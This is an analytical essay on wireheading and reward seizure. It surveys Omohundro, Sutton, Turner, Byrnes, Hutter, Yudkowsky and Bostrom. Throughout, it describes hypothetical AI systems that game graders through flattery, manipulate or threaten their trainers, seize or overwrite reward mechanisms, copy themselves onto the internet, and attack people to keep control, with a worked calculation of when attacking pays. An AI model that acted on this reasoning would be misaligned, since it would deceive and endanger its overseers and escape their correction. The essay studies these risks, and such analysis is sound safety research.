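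Yampolskiy also considers why some people wirehead if intelligent agents would refuse. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so for someone without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as anything else. He thinks people with a strong commitment, such as Gandhi or Mother Teresa, are less likely to do it. He supports this with research suggesting that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, which he explains as exploration by people without a set goal. The research is weak evidence for his explanation, since curiosity or opportunity could produce the same pattern. But it counts against the idea that intelligence is enough to prevent wireheading, and the refusal argument also depends on more than intelligence.

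### Where the chess machine gets its goal

An agent that maximises U will, almost by definition, judge a proposed change by U. The argument also assumes that U refers to the world, which is much less secure. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro made this a condition, saying that the machine refuses if its internal model correctly represents "games of chess" and "winning". In his AGI-08 talk, the machine whose goal is a large number in a register can run the same simulation, with the same foresight, and learn that it would win no more games. But it adopts the routine anyway, because the register would then hold a count in the billions instead of 6,000.

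The second machine may know that the register was supposed to measure wins, just as an addict may know what pleasure is for. An agent can know the difference between its goal and a proxy for it and still want the proxy. Yampolskiy blurs this point when he reports that many experts believe superintelligent AI will be safe because it will know the difference.

The expected utility theorem doesn't help to decide what a machine will want either. It rules out inconsistent preferences, such as those of the driver who goes round in circles, but a machine that always prefers a larger number in its register is consistent. Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a superintelligent machine could have its register as its final goal, and its intelligence would give it no reason to care about chess instead.

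Later writers judged Omohundro's wider thesis about AI drives similarly. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence that a generic AI design could have these drives, but treats the claim that it very likely would as a separate, stronger one. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call his arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Dewey and Hibbard worked out formal versions of the argument that agents would refuse to wirehead. Hibbard says he himself avoids methamphetamine because his motives refer to his model of the world.

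Omohundro's explanation of why people are vulnerable to wireheading is more useful here than Yampolskiy's. Omohundro asks us to imagine that we had evolved the chess machine instead of designing it, and that it couldn't access its own internals while it evolved. A sensor detects each win and adds it to the counter. A machine whose goal is to raise the counter would then do as well as one whose goal is to win, because winning is the only way to raise it. Evolution might therefore produce a machine whose utility function is the counter. If we then gave this machine access to its internals, it would correctly conclude that it could do much better by raising the counter directly and ignoring the chessboard.

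Omohundro concluded that a system that can modify itself must also understand itself and represent its true goals, or it will be vulnerable to manipulating the signal that stands in for them. He had no estimate of how often evolution would produce vulnerable machines, and people are a mixed example. They can corrupt their pleasure signal with drugs, but he observed that most avoid the worst addictions, with some help from laws, social pressure and treatment.

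His evolved machine is much like a system that engineers train by reward, since in both cases an outside process selects behaviour by its score. In 2007 Omohundro noted that many approaches to AI did not use explicit utility functions, and warned that if designers did not choose one, the systems would eventually choose for themselves. If a trained chess machine had only ever raised its counter by winning, its record would fit either the goal of winning or the goal of raising the counter, as with the greenhouse controller that had only ever heated the air. The machine would then protect whichever goal it wrote into its explicit utility function.

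## The reward hypothesis and the expectation that learners will want reward

A machine that judges every change by its current goals will protect whatever goals it has, so we can't use the refusal argument to predict what a machine trained by reward will want. Many people have thought it obvious that a machine trained with reward will want reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a central idea in reinforcement learning, seems to support them.

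### What Sutton proposed

Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". A scalar signal is a single number. Because the agent maximises the sum over time, it may give up reward now to get more later. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the claim to 2004, three years before Omohundro compared wireheading to crack.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis as a way to organise thinking about goals, and credits it with starting the field's research programme. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives several examples of how engineers can express a goal as rewards. A robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, so the quickest route earns the highest total. A chess program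 gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Sutton and Barto were less categorical in their *Reinforcement Learning* lecture slides. They asked whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal, and answered "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

In an interview that AIhub published, Sutton called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces this definition to the AI pioneer John McCarthy and points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward can express every goal, then anyone who solves reinforcement learning has also solved AI. Sutton was explaining how people can specify goals for a machine and why his field's research might be enough to solve AI, not forecasting what a trained system would care about.

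### Why the textbook agent cannot tamper

In Sutton and Barto's framework, the agent sends actions to its environment, and the environment returns a reward and some information about its state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the boundary between agent and environment where the agent's complete control ends, so anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually outside the agent. The machinery that computes its reward is also outside the agent, even if it is inside the robot's body. The chapter explains that the reward computation defines the agent's task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how the computation works.

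By this rule, the greenhouse controller's reward register is outside the agent, even though it is in the controller's own memory. If the controller could write any number there, the engineers would have drawn the line in the wrong place. The rule excludes this kind of tampering by definition but doesn't prevent it in a real machine. An engineer who adopts the framework is assuming that the register is secured by some other means.

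Tampering can also re-enter the framework as an ordinary action. Suppose the controller can reach the register only through six difficult steps. It then doesn't control its reward arbitrarily, so the framework applies. The framework represents the environment by p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. If the sixth step brings a reward of 100, p includes that reward like any other, without marking the steps as cheating, and the best policy is to take them.

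The chapter does warn about badly chosen rewards. If designers reward a chess program for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game, which would be reward hacking but not wireheading.

### Which goals reward can express

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton and colleagues (2021) proposed a larger hypothesis about where abilities come from. They suggested that the general aim of maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence. Researchers had often given each ability its own goal, for example by treating perception as object recognition and language as partly a matter of parsing sentences.

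Mathematical work has focused on Sutton's earlier claim. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to convey a task to a learner, Bob. They proved that some tasks cannot be conveyed with a Markov reward, which depends on Bob's current situation and action but not on what he did earlier. For instance, Alice might want Bob to pick any of the four directions on a grid and keep moving that way. No reward based only on his current position and move can make the four acceptable behaviours rank above all the others.

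The greenhouse gives a simple version of another of their cases. Suppose the owner wants the heater on for exactly one half of the night, either one, and the reward for each half depends only on what the controller does in that half. "On, then off" and "off, then on" must both earn the highest possible total, M. Together they include each of the four possible half-night rewards once, so those four rewards add up to 2M. "On, then on" and "off, then off" together include the same four rewards, so their totals also add up to 2M. Neither total can be more than M, so both must equal M. The controller therefore earns as much for leaving the heater on or off all night as it does for doing what the owner wants.

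Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen tasks in small artificial environments and, under nearly every setting, found some tasks that no reward function could express. They proved that even when Alice can write a reward for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so she may need to know exactly where Bob will operate.

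The obstacle in the heater example is that the controller's state doesn't record whether the heater has already run. If it did, the reward for the second half could depend on that. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and his co-authors later resolved their case by enlarging the state.

Bowling and colleagues went on to work out exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the expected utility theorem that Omohundro relied on:

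- The agent can compare any two prospects, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues added a fifth condition, about time. Adding the same first step to the start of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. The value of a history then has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the first step, h is everything after it, r is the reward and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If two histories are worth 10 and 6 and γ is 0.9, adding the step reduces the gap from 4 to 3.6, whatever the step's reward. They proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

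Some everyday goals do not meet these conditions. Suppose the greenhouse owner wants as much warmth as possible, provided that expected fuel use stays within a budget. Plan A gives 5 units of warmth and uses exactly the budget. Plan B gives 10 units but goes two litres over, so the owner prefers A. Plan C gives no warmth and uses two litres less than the budget. Now suppose the owner must choose between two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. Both stay within the budget on average, but the one with B gives an expected 5 units of warmth instead of 2.5, so the owner prefers it. This breaks the condition that adding the same chance of C to both options should not change which one the owner prefers. Goals that involve values no one can rank against each other, such as justice and mercy on some accounts, break the first condition.

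The theorem has less bearing on wireheading than its subject suggests. Bowling and colleagues note that the four classical conditions already guarantee a looser kind of reward, which may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the utility that the step adds. Omohundro's chess machine values games won, so in this sense it gets a reward of 1 for each win and 0 for raising its counter. It fits the reward hypothesis but does not wirehead, because this reward is part of our description of what the machine values, whereas a wirehead seizes a number that a physical device produces.

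In practice a designer usually supplies the reward, and in that case Bowling and colleagues define the goal over what the designer observes. This creates a different problem, because a greenhouse owner who sees only the thermometer reading cannot give more reward for warming the air than for warming just the thermometer, even if her preferences satisfy all the conditions.

### Describing, selecting and wanting

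People can easily run three statements together:

- We can describe goals as the maximisation of reward.
- Training selects behaviour that gets reward.
- The trained system wants reward.

Mathematicians can settle whether a goal can be described as maximizing reward, and engineers can check whether training selects for reward by watching whether scores rise. Neither result shows whether the greenhouse controller wants warm air or a high temperature reading.

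Within a page, Sutton and Barto move from a claim about goals to a claim about learning. They present the reward hypothesis as an account of what we mean by goals, give the examples of the walking robot and the chess program, and then say that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". This is an idealisation, since real learners often fall short of the maximum. Earlier in the chapter, they describe rewards as numbers that "the agent seeks to maximize over time", which suggests that the agent wants reward. Both phrasings are harmless in a textbook where "agent" means an ideal maximiser, but they can mislead a reader who applies them to a trained neural network.

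Abel and colleagues open by calling reward "the driving force for reinforcement-learning agents" and define Bob as a learner that maximises reward, but they deliberately leave aside how reward shapes learning. They also call for future work on whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour. Their theorems therefore describe what Bob would do if he maximised reward, but leave open whether training would produce such a learner.

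Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that any system able to achieve every kind of goal would have to maximise expected reward, "at least implicitly". The chess machine does so implicitly, without caring about its counter. A reader who overlooks that qualification could take the footnote to mean that every sufficiently capable system wants reward. Ring and Orseau made a similar leap when they went from ideal agents to real ones.

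### Turner's argument that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the inference that because reward selects an agent's behavior, the agent will want reward. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks trained by reward, "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal", and that we should not think of reward as a utility function. In his phrase, reward chisels "cognitive grooves" into the agent.

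He illustrates this with a system that learns to put trash away. The trainer presses a reward button whenever the system drops trash into the bin. At that moment the network is processing the trash, the bin and its own movements, and the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action. After many repetitions, the system has strong routines for recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away. It can do all this without representing the button or the number the button sends.

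Suppose the system later learns what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, and so to put away less trash. If its goal is to put trash away, it leaves the button alone, as Omohundro's chess machine does with its counter. But Omohundro assumed that his machine had a goal about the world, whereas Turner gives a reason to expect training to produce one.

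His point about utility functions fits a distinction that Abel and colleagues take from earlier work. Reward can define the task, but it can also act as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn. A trainer might begin by rewarding the system for turning towards the trash, only because this makes the next lesson easier. Someone who assumed that the reward showed what the trainer valued would wrongly conclude that the system should keep turning towards trash.

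In Turner's mechanism, training strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action. If the system was thinking about trash, it comes to care more about trash, but if it was thinking about how to get a high score, training strengthens that thinking instead. The mechanism therefore shows that a system trained on reward will not necessarily want it, but does not alone establish Turner's stronger claim that agents will not come to value reward.

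### A button that training never reaches

The argument is most persuasive when a system learns only from actions it has actually taken. Suppose its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, presses the reward button with a probability of one in a million per episode, where an episode is one run through the task. The chance that it presses the button at least once in 10,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

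or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of training runs, the algorithm never has a press to reinforce. It makes no difference whether the button would have paid 100 or a billion, because the system never receives the payment.

With the same policy, the chance of at least one button press rises from about 63 per cent over a million episodes to over 99 per cent over five million. The chance of a press in any one episode may also change during training. It could fall as the system gets into the habit of doing its task, or rise as it learns skills that happen to bring it nearer the button.

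How much one press changes the policy also matters. If a press doubles the probability to two in a million, the chance of another in the next 10,000 episodes is still only about 2 per cent. If the reward is so large that one press raises the probability to one in a thousand, another press in that time is almost certain, and the habit can grow quickly. The system would then have a strong tendency to press the button, though this alone would not show that it had a general desire for reward.

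The figure of one in a million applies to a system that comes across the button by accident, for example by taking six unusual steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. A more skilful system that got each step right half the time would succeed once in 64 attempts, but it would need a reason to try, which a system that plans ahead may have.

### Agents that plan

Some agents learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of different plans before acting. If the model also predicts reward, the agent can discover that a plan would bring a high reward without trying it. For example, a greenhouse controller might only ever have heated the air. Its experience would fit a model in which reward depends on warmth just as well as one in which reward is the number in the register. The warmth model predicts a reward of 2 for overwriting the register, but the register model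 predicts 100.

The controller might adopt the register model after reading its own code. If its designers built it to carry out the plan with the highest predicted reward, it would then overwrite the register at the first opportunity. The one-in-a-million calculation does not apply here, because the controller would find the plan by search rather than by chance. This reply is a strong answer to the view that a system must try the button before it can pursue it. But it assumes an agent built to pursue predicted reward, so it does not show that training alone would give a system that aim.

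Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, considers a related design in *Reward button alignment* (2025). His agent has a model of the world and a value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. It chooses the plan its value function rates most highly, then adjusts the value function to match the reward it receives. The programmers connect the reward to a button and promise to press it when the agent does what they ask. Byrnes expects the agent to want them to press it. He calls the programmers' approach a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button and wipe out humanity to stop anyone interfering.

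Byrnes thinks a few presses of the button would be enough to make his agent plan skilfully for more. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to become very good at Go, but he does not think all reinforcement learning has this limitation. For example, a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to go back, including how to book a table and which bus to take when the road is closed.

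However, Byrnes also thinks that the agent needs those few presses and that telling it about the button would not be enough, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing that they exist. His agent therefore needs a little experience before it will plan to press the button, which puts it between the other two cases. Turner's system needs to stumble on the button and then have the habit reinforced, while an agent built to maximise predicted reward may need no experience of the button at all.

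Byrnes also requires that the agent already understand the world well and that it see the press on video just before the reward arrives, so that it associates the two. Any competing drives, such as curiosity, must be weak or switched off. One reader objected that drug addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, so a more intelligent agent might try to remove its own craving. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives, which the programmers in his scenario would have removed.

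Even then, he is unsure exactly what the agent would want. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, build a robot to do it, or make more buttons. He thinks the results are hard to predict because the agent would be applying its value function to situations unlike any it had learned from. The agent would also want a visible event, the pressing of the button, and not necessarily the number that the press sends. His account matches Turner's in that the agent comes to value something that accompanied reward, in this case the reward button.

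The two accounts' practical advice is also compatible. Turner advises keeping the button away from the system early in training, and Byrnes describes what could happen if programmers deliberately showed it to the system. Byrnes also considers hiding the button. The programmers could pause the agent after it sent an email, score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already delivered, so that sending a good email simply felt satisfying. He still expects this agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power, so an agent could be very dangerous without any interest in its reward button.

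### When scoring well is useful in every task

Another reply to Turner accepts his mechanism but disagrees about what it would strengthen. Suppose engineers train one system on a thousand tasks, each scored in its own way, for a million episodes. A routine for recognising trash helps with one task, so training strengthens it about a thousand times. A routine for working out what scores well and then doing it could help in every episode, so training might strengthen it a million times, which would leave the system with a general aim of scoring well.

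A routine for working out what the designers want would be just as general. If the scores are always accurate, the two routines lead to the same actions and training strengthens both equally. But scores are rarely perfect. If the scoring rewards the wrong answer in 50 out of every 1,000 episodes, a system that always does what the designers want is rewarded in 950 of them, while one that correctly predicts the scoring is rewarded in all 1,000. Training then favours the second system, if it arises at all. Turner's point that training selects equally for reward and for whatever accompanies it doesn't apply here, because doing what the designers want doesn't always earn reward during training.

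This advantage is real, but a system could gain most of it through narrower habits. If most of the errors came from graders who liked flattery, the system could raise its score by learning to flatter them, without developing any wider interest in scores. The argument is stronger for systems that face many kinds of scoring error, since no single habit would exploit them all.

Even a system that aimed to score well might not seize its reward. A system that wanted the grader's approval could try to please or deceive the grader, but it would gain nothing by changing a stored number that the grader never saw. A system that wanted the stored number to be high would have a reason to change it directly. Both systems get the same rewards as long as the computer faithfully stores the grader's verdict throughout training.

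## Warnings about machines built to maximise reward

Several early writers assumed a powerful system whose goal was its reward and asked what it would do, setting aside the question of what training would produce. Hutter, Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave the best-known answers.

### Hutter on threats, drugs and death

In April 2002 Hutter introduced his theory to a public mailing list. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2002) replied, in an email headed *Re: decision theory papers*, that the theory left the hard part to whatever calculates the rewards. Unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, Dai wrote, the agent can exploit the evaluator's weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. He suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and giving it objectives about the state of the world. People care about things they will never perceive, such as what happens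 after they die, and a reward signal cannot capture that. Dai admitted that this would be very difficult because little of the necessary theory existed. He later recalled that Hutter had not answered.

Hutter discussed the problem in a technical report, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), and again in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human teachers or by threatening them. He called this "a general sociological problem" that successful AI would cause, and thought it was not specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours can manipulate us. But AIXI has a reason to do so whenever manipulation would bring more reward, while a machine with some other goal may be able to manipulate us and have no reason to.

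Hutter also considered cases where there are no people to manipulate, for example because a robot's reward depends on the condition of its own body. AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback" in such cases, but he thought it would probably resist doing so, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

This reasoning works only if hacking shortens the robot's life. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.8 a day by looking after itself and expects to last 10,000 days, for a total of 8,000. If it hacks its reward, it gets 1 a day, but if it stops charging its battery and dies after three days, its total is 3. If it hacks its reward and keeps charging its battery, its total is 10,000. Addicts often neglect themselves because a drug changes what they want and how well they think. A high reward doesn't change AIXI's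 goal or impair its reasoning, so it continues to choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asked whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten teachers to get more reward and answered "Likely yes". He still thought it unlikely to hack its reward system, and he left open whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly. He repeated his view on hacking in a review of AIXI theory that year and cited Ring and Orseau, who had argued the opposite in 2011.

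Hutter expected the agent AIXI to put pressure on the teachers who issue its reward, but he doubted that it would rewire itself. Taking control of the people who issue the reward counts as reward seizure, so he predicted a form of it.

### Yudkowsky's reward button and Hibbard's smiling faces

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI whose permanent goal is a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them. He warned that it might go on to tile the solar system with "ever-larger floating-point representations of total reward". Floating point is a computer format for storing numbers. The usual 64-bit version holds numbers up to about 1.8 × 10^308, so storing a larger total takes more memory, and eventually more matter to build it from.

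AIXI would not have this particular reason to expand. Hutter fixes in advance a finite set of possible perceptions, which include rewards, so there is a highest reward. Once AIXI receives that reward at every step, it cannot gain from a bigger number.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, gave a different reason, which does apply to AIXI. (FAI is "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is reliably good for people.) In this post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, he discussed how designers might prove that a self-improving machine would keep its goal. Suppose they prove that a version of AIXI will always maximise its "reward channel". The machine might redefine the channel as an internal counter that it can easily increase, instead of the big green button its designers had in mind. The proof would still hold but would be useless. Even if everything worked as Hutter had specified,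 AIXI would reshape everything within its reach to give its reward the best chance of staying at the maximum, with no weight given to anything else, including human lives.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* pairs the reward button with another example, an AI trained to make humans smile. Such an AI might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky based a similar example on a proposal that Hibbard had published in 2001. Hibbard wanted engineers to train a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then base a more intelligent machine's rewards on what the simple one had learned. Yudkowsky asked whether the more intelligent machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

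Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in June 2006, in emails headed *Re: Two draft papers*. In a passage that Hibbard (2006) quotes, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligent machine could easily tell the two kinds of face apart, but doubted that it would classify them as its makers hoped. If the training examples include human smiles marked as good, and dogs, cats and boats marked as bad, but no molecular smiley faces, then a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that does not. Yudkowsky (2006) added that a young AI could not make such objects, so its trainers would have no chance to correct it. By the time it could, the trainers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of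 tiny smiles.

In a 2004 paper, Hibbard proposed that the machine should keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward for getting this right. Yudkowsky thought this had the same flaw, because the machine might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if its reward for learning classifications depended on agreeing with them.

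Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine could learn what people mean by a smile, but this does not show that it would prefer real smiles to whatever it had learned to count as smiles. His proposal to keep the machine learning from people would help only while those people were free to disagree with the machine.

Yudkowsky considered both the smiley-face machine and the machine with the reward button disastrous, but only the second wireheads. If the smiley-face machine's goal were its reward, it could set that number directly and would have no need to build billions of faces. It builds them only if training has given it a goal about faces. So in 2004 Yudkowsky already allowed that a trained machine might end up with a goal other than its reward. He told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but that introducing it would have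 taken too much space.

Yudkowsky also doubted that reinforcement learning would produce powerful AI. He told Hibbard that, on his own model of intelligence, what he called reinforcement learning was not adequate. Hibbard pointed out that, in that case, the friendliness of such a system hardly mattered, because an unintelligent system would not be a threat. Yudkowsky warned about what would go wrong if someone succeeded in building a reward maximiser, but he did not forecast that the first very capable machines would be reward maximisers.

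Yudkowsky did make one broader prediction about how such failures would look. In an email exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, he warned of a "silent catastrophic failure", in which an AI seems to learn everything its makers hoped for until it is intelligent enough to do otherwise. Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but had read nothing by Yudkowsky that even roughly estimated its probability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his confidence came from a theory he had not written down.

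### The dispute over what Hutter had conceded

In 2012 Yudkowsky published a reply to Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that AI researchers usually described their designs too vaguely for anyone to show what was wrong with them. He wrote that Hutter was a rare exception, because the mathematics of AIXI was so clear that Hutter had realised, after some discussion with people from the institute, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

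A reader who knew Hutter slightly doubted this and asked him about it. Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." He referred the reader to *Can Intelligence Explode?* and allowed him to correct the record, but said he had no time for blog discussions.

The reader had also asked Carl Shulman, who had written elsewhere that Yudkowsky's argument had convinced "the AIXI originators". Shulman recalled overhearing part of a conversation at a conference a few years before between Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber, the designer of the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber had resisted at first and agreed later. Shulman thought there might have been an initial misunderstanding, but that what he heard was consistent with Yudkowsky's story.

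Yudkowsky encouraged the reader to publish the correspondence. He suggested that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself" and that people often believe they have always held their present opinions. He also said he might have misremembered and then given Shulman a false memory. When he wrote this, he seems to have thought that Shulman remembered a conversation with Hutter. The reader later apologised for the confusion, which arose because he had taken "the AIXI originators" to mean Hutter.

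Shulman's recollection is therefore some evidence that Schmidhuber came to agree with Yudkowsky, but it is not independent evidence about Hutter. For Hutter, we have only Yudkowsky's memory of a private conversation and Hutter's denial that he said any such thing. No recording or written note of it has been found, so we cannot tell which of them was right. Both may have been sincere. For example, Hutter might have agreed that AIXI would threaten its teachers, as he had written years earlier, and Yudkowsky might have remembered this as agreement that it would kill them.

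Hutter's published work up to 2012 supports part of what Yudkowsky attributed to him. Hutter thought AIXI would probably threaten people for reward, but he did not write that it would kill them, and he thought it would probably not hack its own reward system. "Open questions" is a fair description of his paper as a whole, although he had given a likely answer to the question about threats.

Other statements about AIXI have also been attributed to the wrong person. One forum user remembered Yudkowsky saying in a talk that AIXI would remove every human and then hold down its reward button with a brick, but later realised that someone else had given the talk.

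Hutter has since co-authored much stronger claims. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. They say AIXI will probably come to believe this, since it is true, and that if there is some way to take over the world and keep its reward at the maximum, AIXI will find it and carry it out.

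In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain why more experience might not correct an agent's view of its task. Suppose people send a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. In the greenhouse, for instance, the controller's reward always matches the number in the register, even on a night when the thermometer is wrong. According to an article about the paper in The Decoder, written in the researchers' voice, deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

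These papers come close to the view that Yudkowsky attributed to Hutter in 2012, but they cannot show that Hutter held it that year, because he could have changed his mind by then.

### Bostrom's addict and Dewey's principle

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to maximise its total future reward, with later reward counting for less. People are meant to get such an AI to behave well by rewarding good behaviour, but Bostrom argues that this fails once the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Until then, pleasing the trainer may be its best way to get reward, but afterwards it can get more by seizing the reward mechanism, which Bostrom calls wireheading.

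A machine that has done this may not be harmless, even if it resembles an addict who has lost interest in everything else. Bostrom, like Tyler, points out that even an addict has to secure a supply of the drug. Holding the signal at its maximum may also take very little of the machine's time or intelligence. Since it values nothing but reward, it will use its remaining abilities to make the signal stronger or longer-lasting, or to reduce the risk of interruption. It could always build another backup system, and if it could not think of any more precautions, it could build more computers to look for them.

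That prediction is about a machine with a stated goal, but Bostrom goes further later in the book, when he discusses whether reinforcement learning could give an AI good values. As a backgammon program improves its estimates of how good each position is, he says, it is learning which positions lead to reward, not acquiring new final values. Insofar as a reinforcement-learning agent has a final goal, he writes, that goal is always to maximise future reward. He concludes that any such agent is likely to wirehead if its model of the world becomes good enough for it to recognise the option.

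Of these writers' statements, this comes closest to the prediction people now attribute to classical theory. It covers a family of learning systems and depends on how capable they become. But Bostrom hedged it with "in so far as", and he did not say that every advanced AI would be a reinforcement learner. He thought designers might still use reinforcement learning safely if they made it subordinate to a motivation system not organised around maximising reward.

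The weak point is his claim that the agent's final goal remains reward. Some participants in online discussions of AIXI were already disputing this in the early 2010s. One described a robot rewarded for writing prime numbers on a blackboard. The learning algorithm builds a model that predicts reward from what is on the board, and the robot acts to make that prediction as high as possible. Pressing the reward button adds no primes to the board, so the model predicts no extra reward from pressing it, and the robot has no reason to do so. Another participant replied that the algorithm would still be running, so once the robot discovered the button, it would learn that pressing it brought more reward than finding primes, and would wirehead. Their disagreement depends on whether the robot would press the button in the first place, which is also central to Turner's later argument.

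Daniel Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014) argued more cautiously that as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both more important and more difficult. Researchers had been able to neglect this problem while they concentrated on making agents good at achieving arbitrary goals, but Dewey expected that to change.

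Closing off unintended routes to a high reward might become more difficult as agents become more capable, partly because a more capable agent can find more of them. Suppose the designers have a 99 per cent chance of closing off each route. If the agent can find three routes, there is a 97 per cent chance that all of them are closed. If it can find 300, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that no designer can close every loophole against an agent that could gain enough power to control how people reward it.

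Dewey's principle is not a prediction about what a trained system will want. It could hold for systems that never think about reward, because they would still learn bad habits from a badly designed one. It would also hold if designers always succeeded, as long as their work kept getting harder. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* (2014) relies more on ideal agents, using ones inspired by AIXI as models for AI safety work. This approach is most useful if advanced systems turn out to resemble AIXI.

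### Would a machine with its own button go idle?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a machine that controlled its own reward to go on acquiring resources. Others thought it would stop. In one online debate about AIXI, a participant suggested that after seizing its reward button, AIXI might do nothing but press it, fly off in a spaceship to somewhere with plenty of solar energy, or kill everyone so that nobody could turn it off.

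The argument that the machine will stay idle once it has its button holds only if its future reward is certain. Every plan that includes pressing the button would then bring the maximum reward, so the machine would have no reason to do anything more ambitious. If there is any chance that someone will take the button away, a plan that lowers that chance is worth more than one that does not.

Whether the difference is large enough to matter depends on how far ahead the machine looks and on how dangerous it is to act. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 each day while it holds the button. Each day there is a chance q that someone takes the button away for good. It could instead attack everyone who might do so, with a chance f of failing at once and getting nothing. If it succeeds, it keeps the button for ever. Let each day's reward count for γ times as much as the day before's. Waiting and attacking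 are then worth

V(wait) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

V(attack) = (1 − f) / (1 − γ).

Let q be one in 10,000 and f be 1 per cent. If γ is 0.9, waiting is worth about 9.99 and attacking is worth 9.9, so the machine waits and keeps pressing its button. If γ is 0.99999, waiting is worth about 9,091 and attacking is worth 99,000. This more patient machine would attack even if it had a 90 per cent chance of failing. But impatience is not a complete safeguard, because the impatient machine would also attack if its chance of failure fell below about 0.09 per cent.

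AIXI in its simplest form does not discount the future. It adds up its rewards until the end of a fixed lifetime, which Hutter allows to be as long as we like, so it would usually behave like the patient machine. Yudkowsky recalled that Hutter once responded to this concern by proposing a version that discounted the future so steeply that it would stay in its box pressing the button as long as it did not expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds.

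Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use a short horizon for a similar purpose. They describe an agent that maximises only the reward in its current episode and runs in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that episode's reward.

A very long horizon can make an agent less active. Hutter noted that "immortality can cause laziness". An agent with unlimited time and no discounting may lose nothing by putting off a task for a day, and it can reason the same way the next day.

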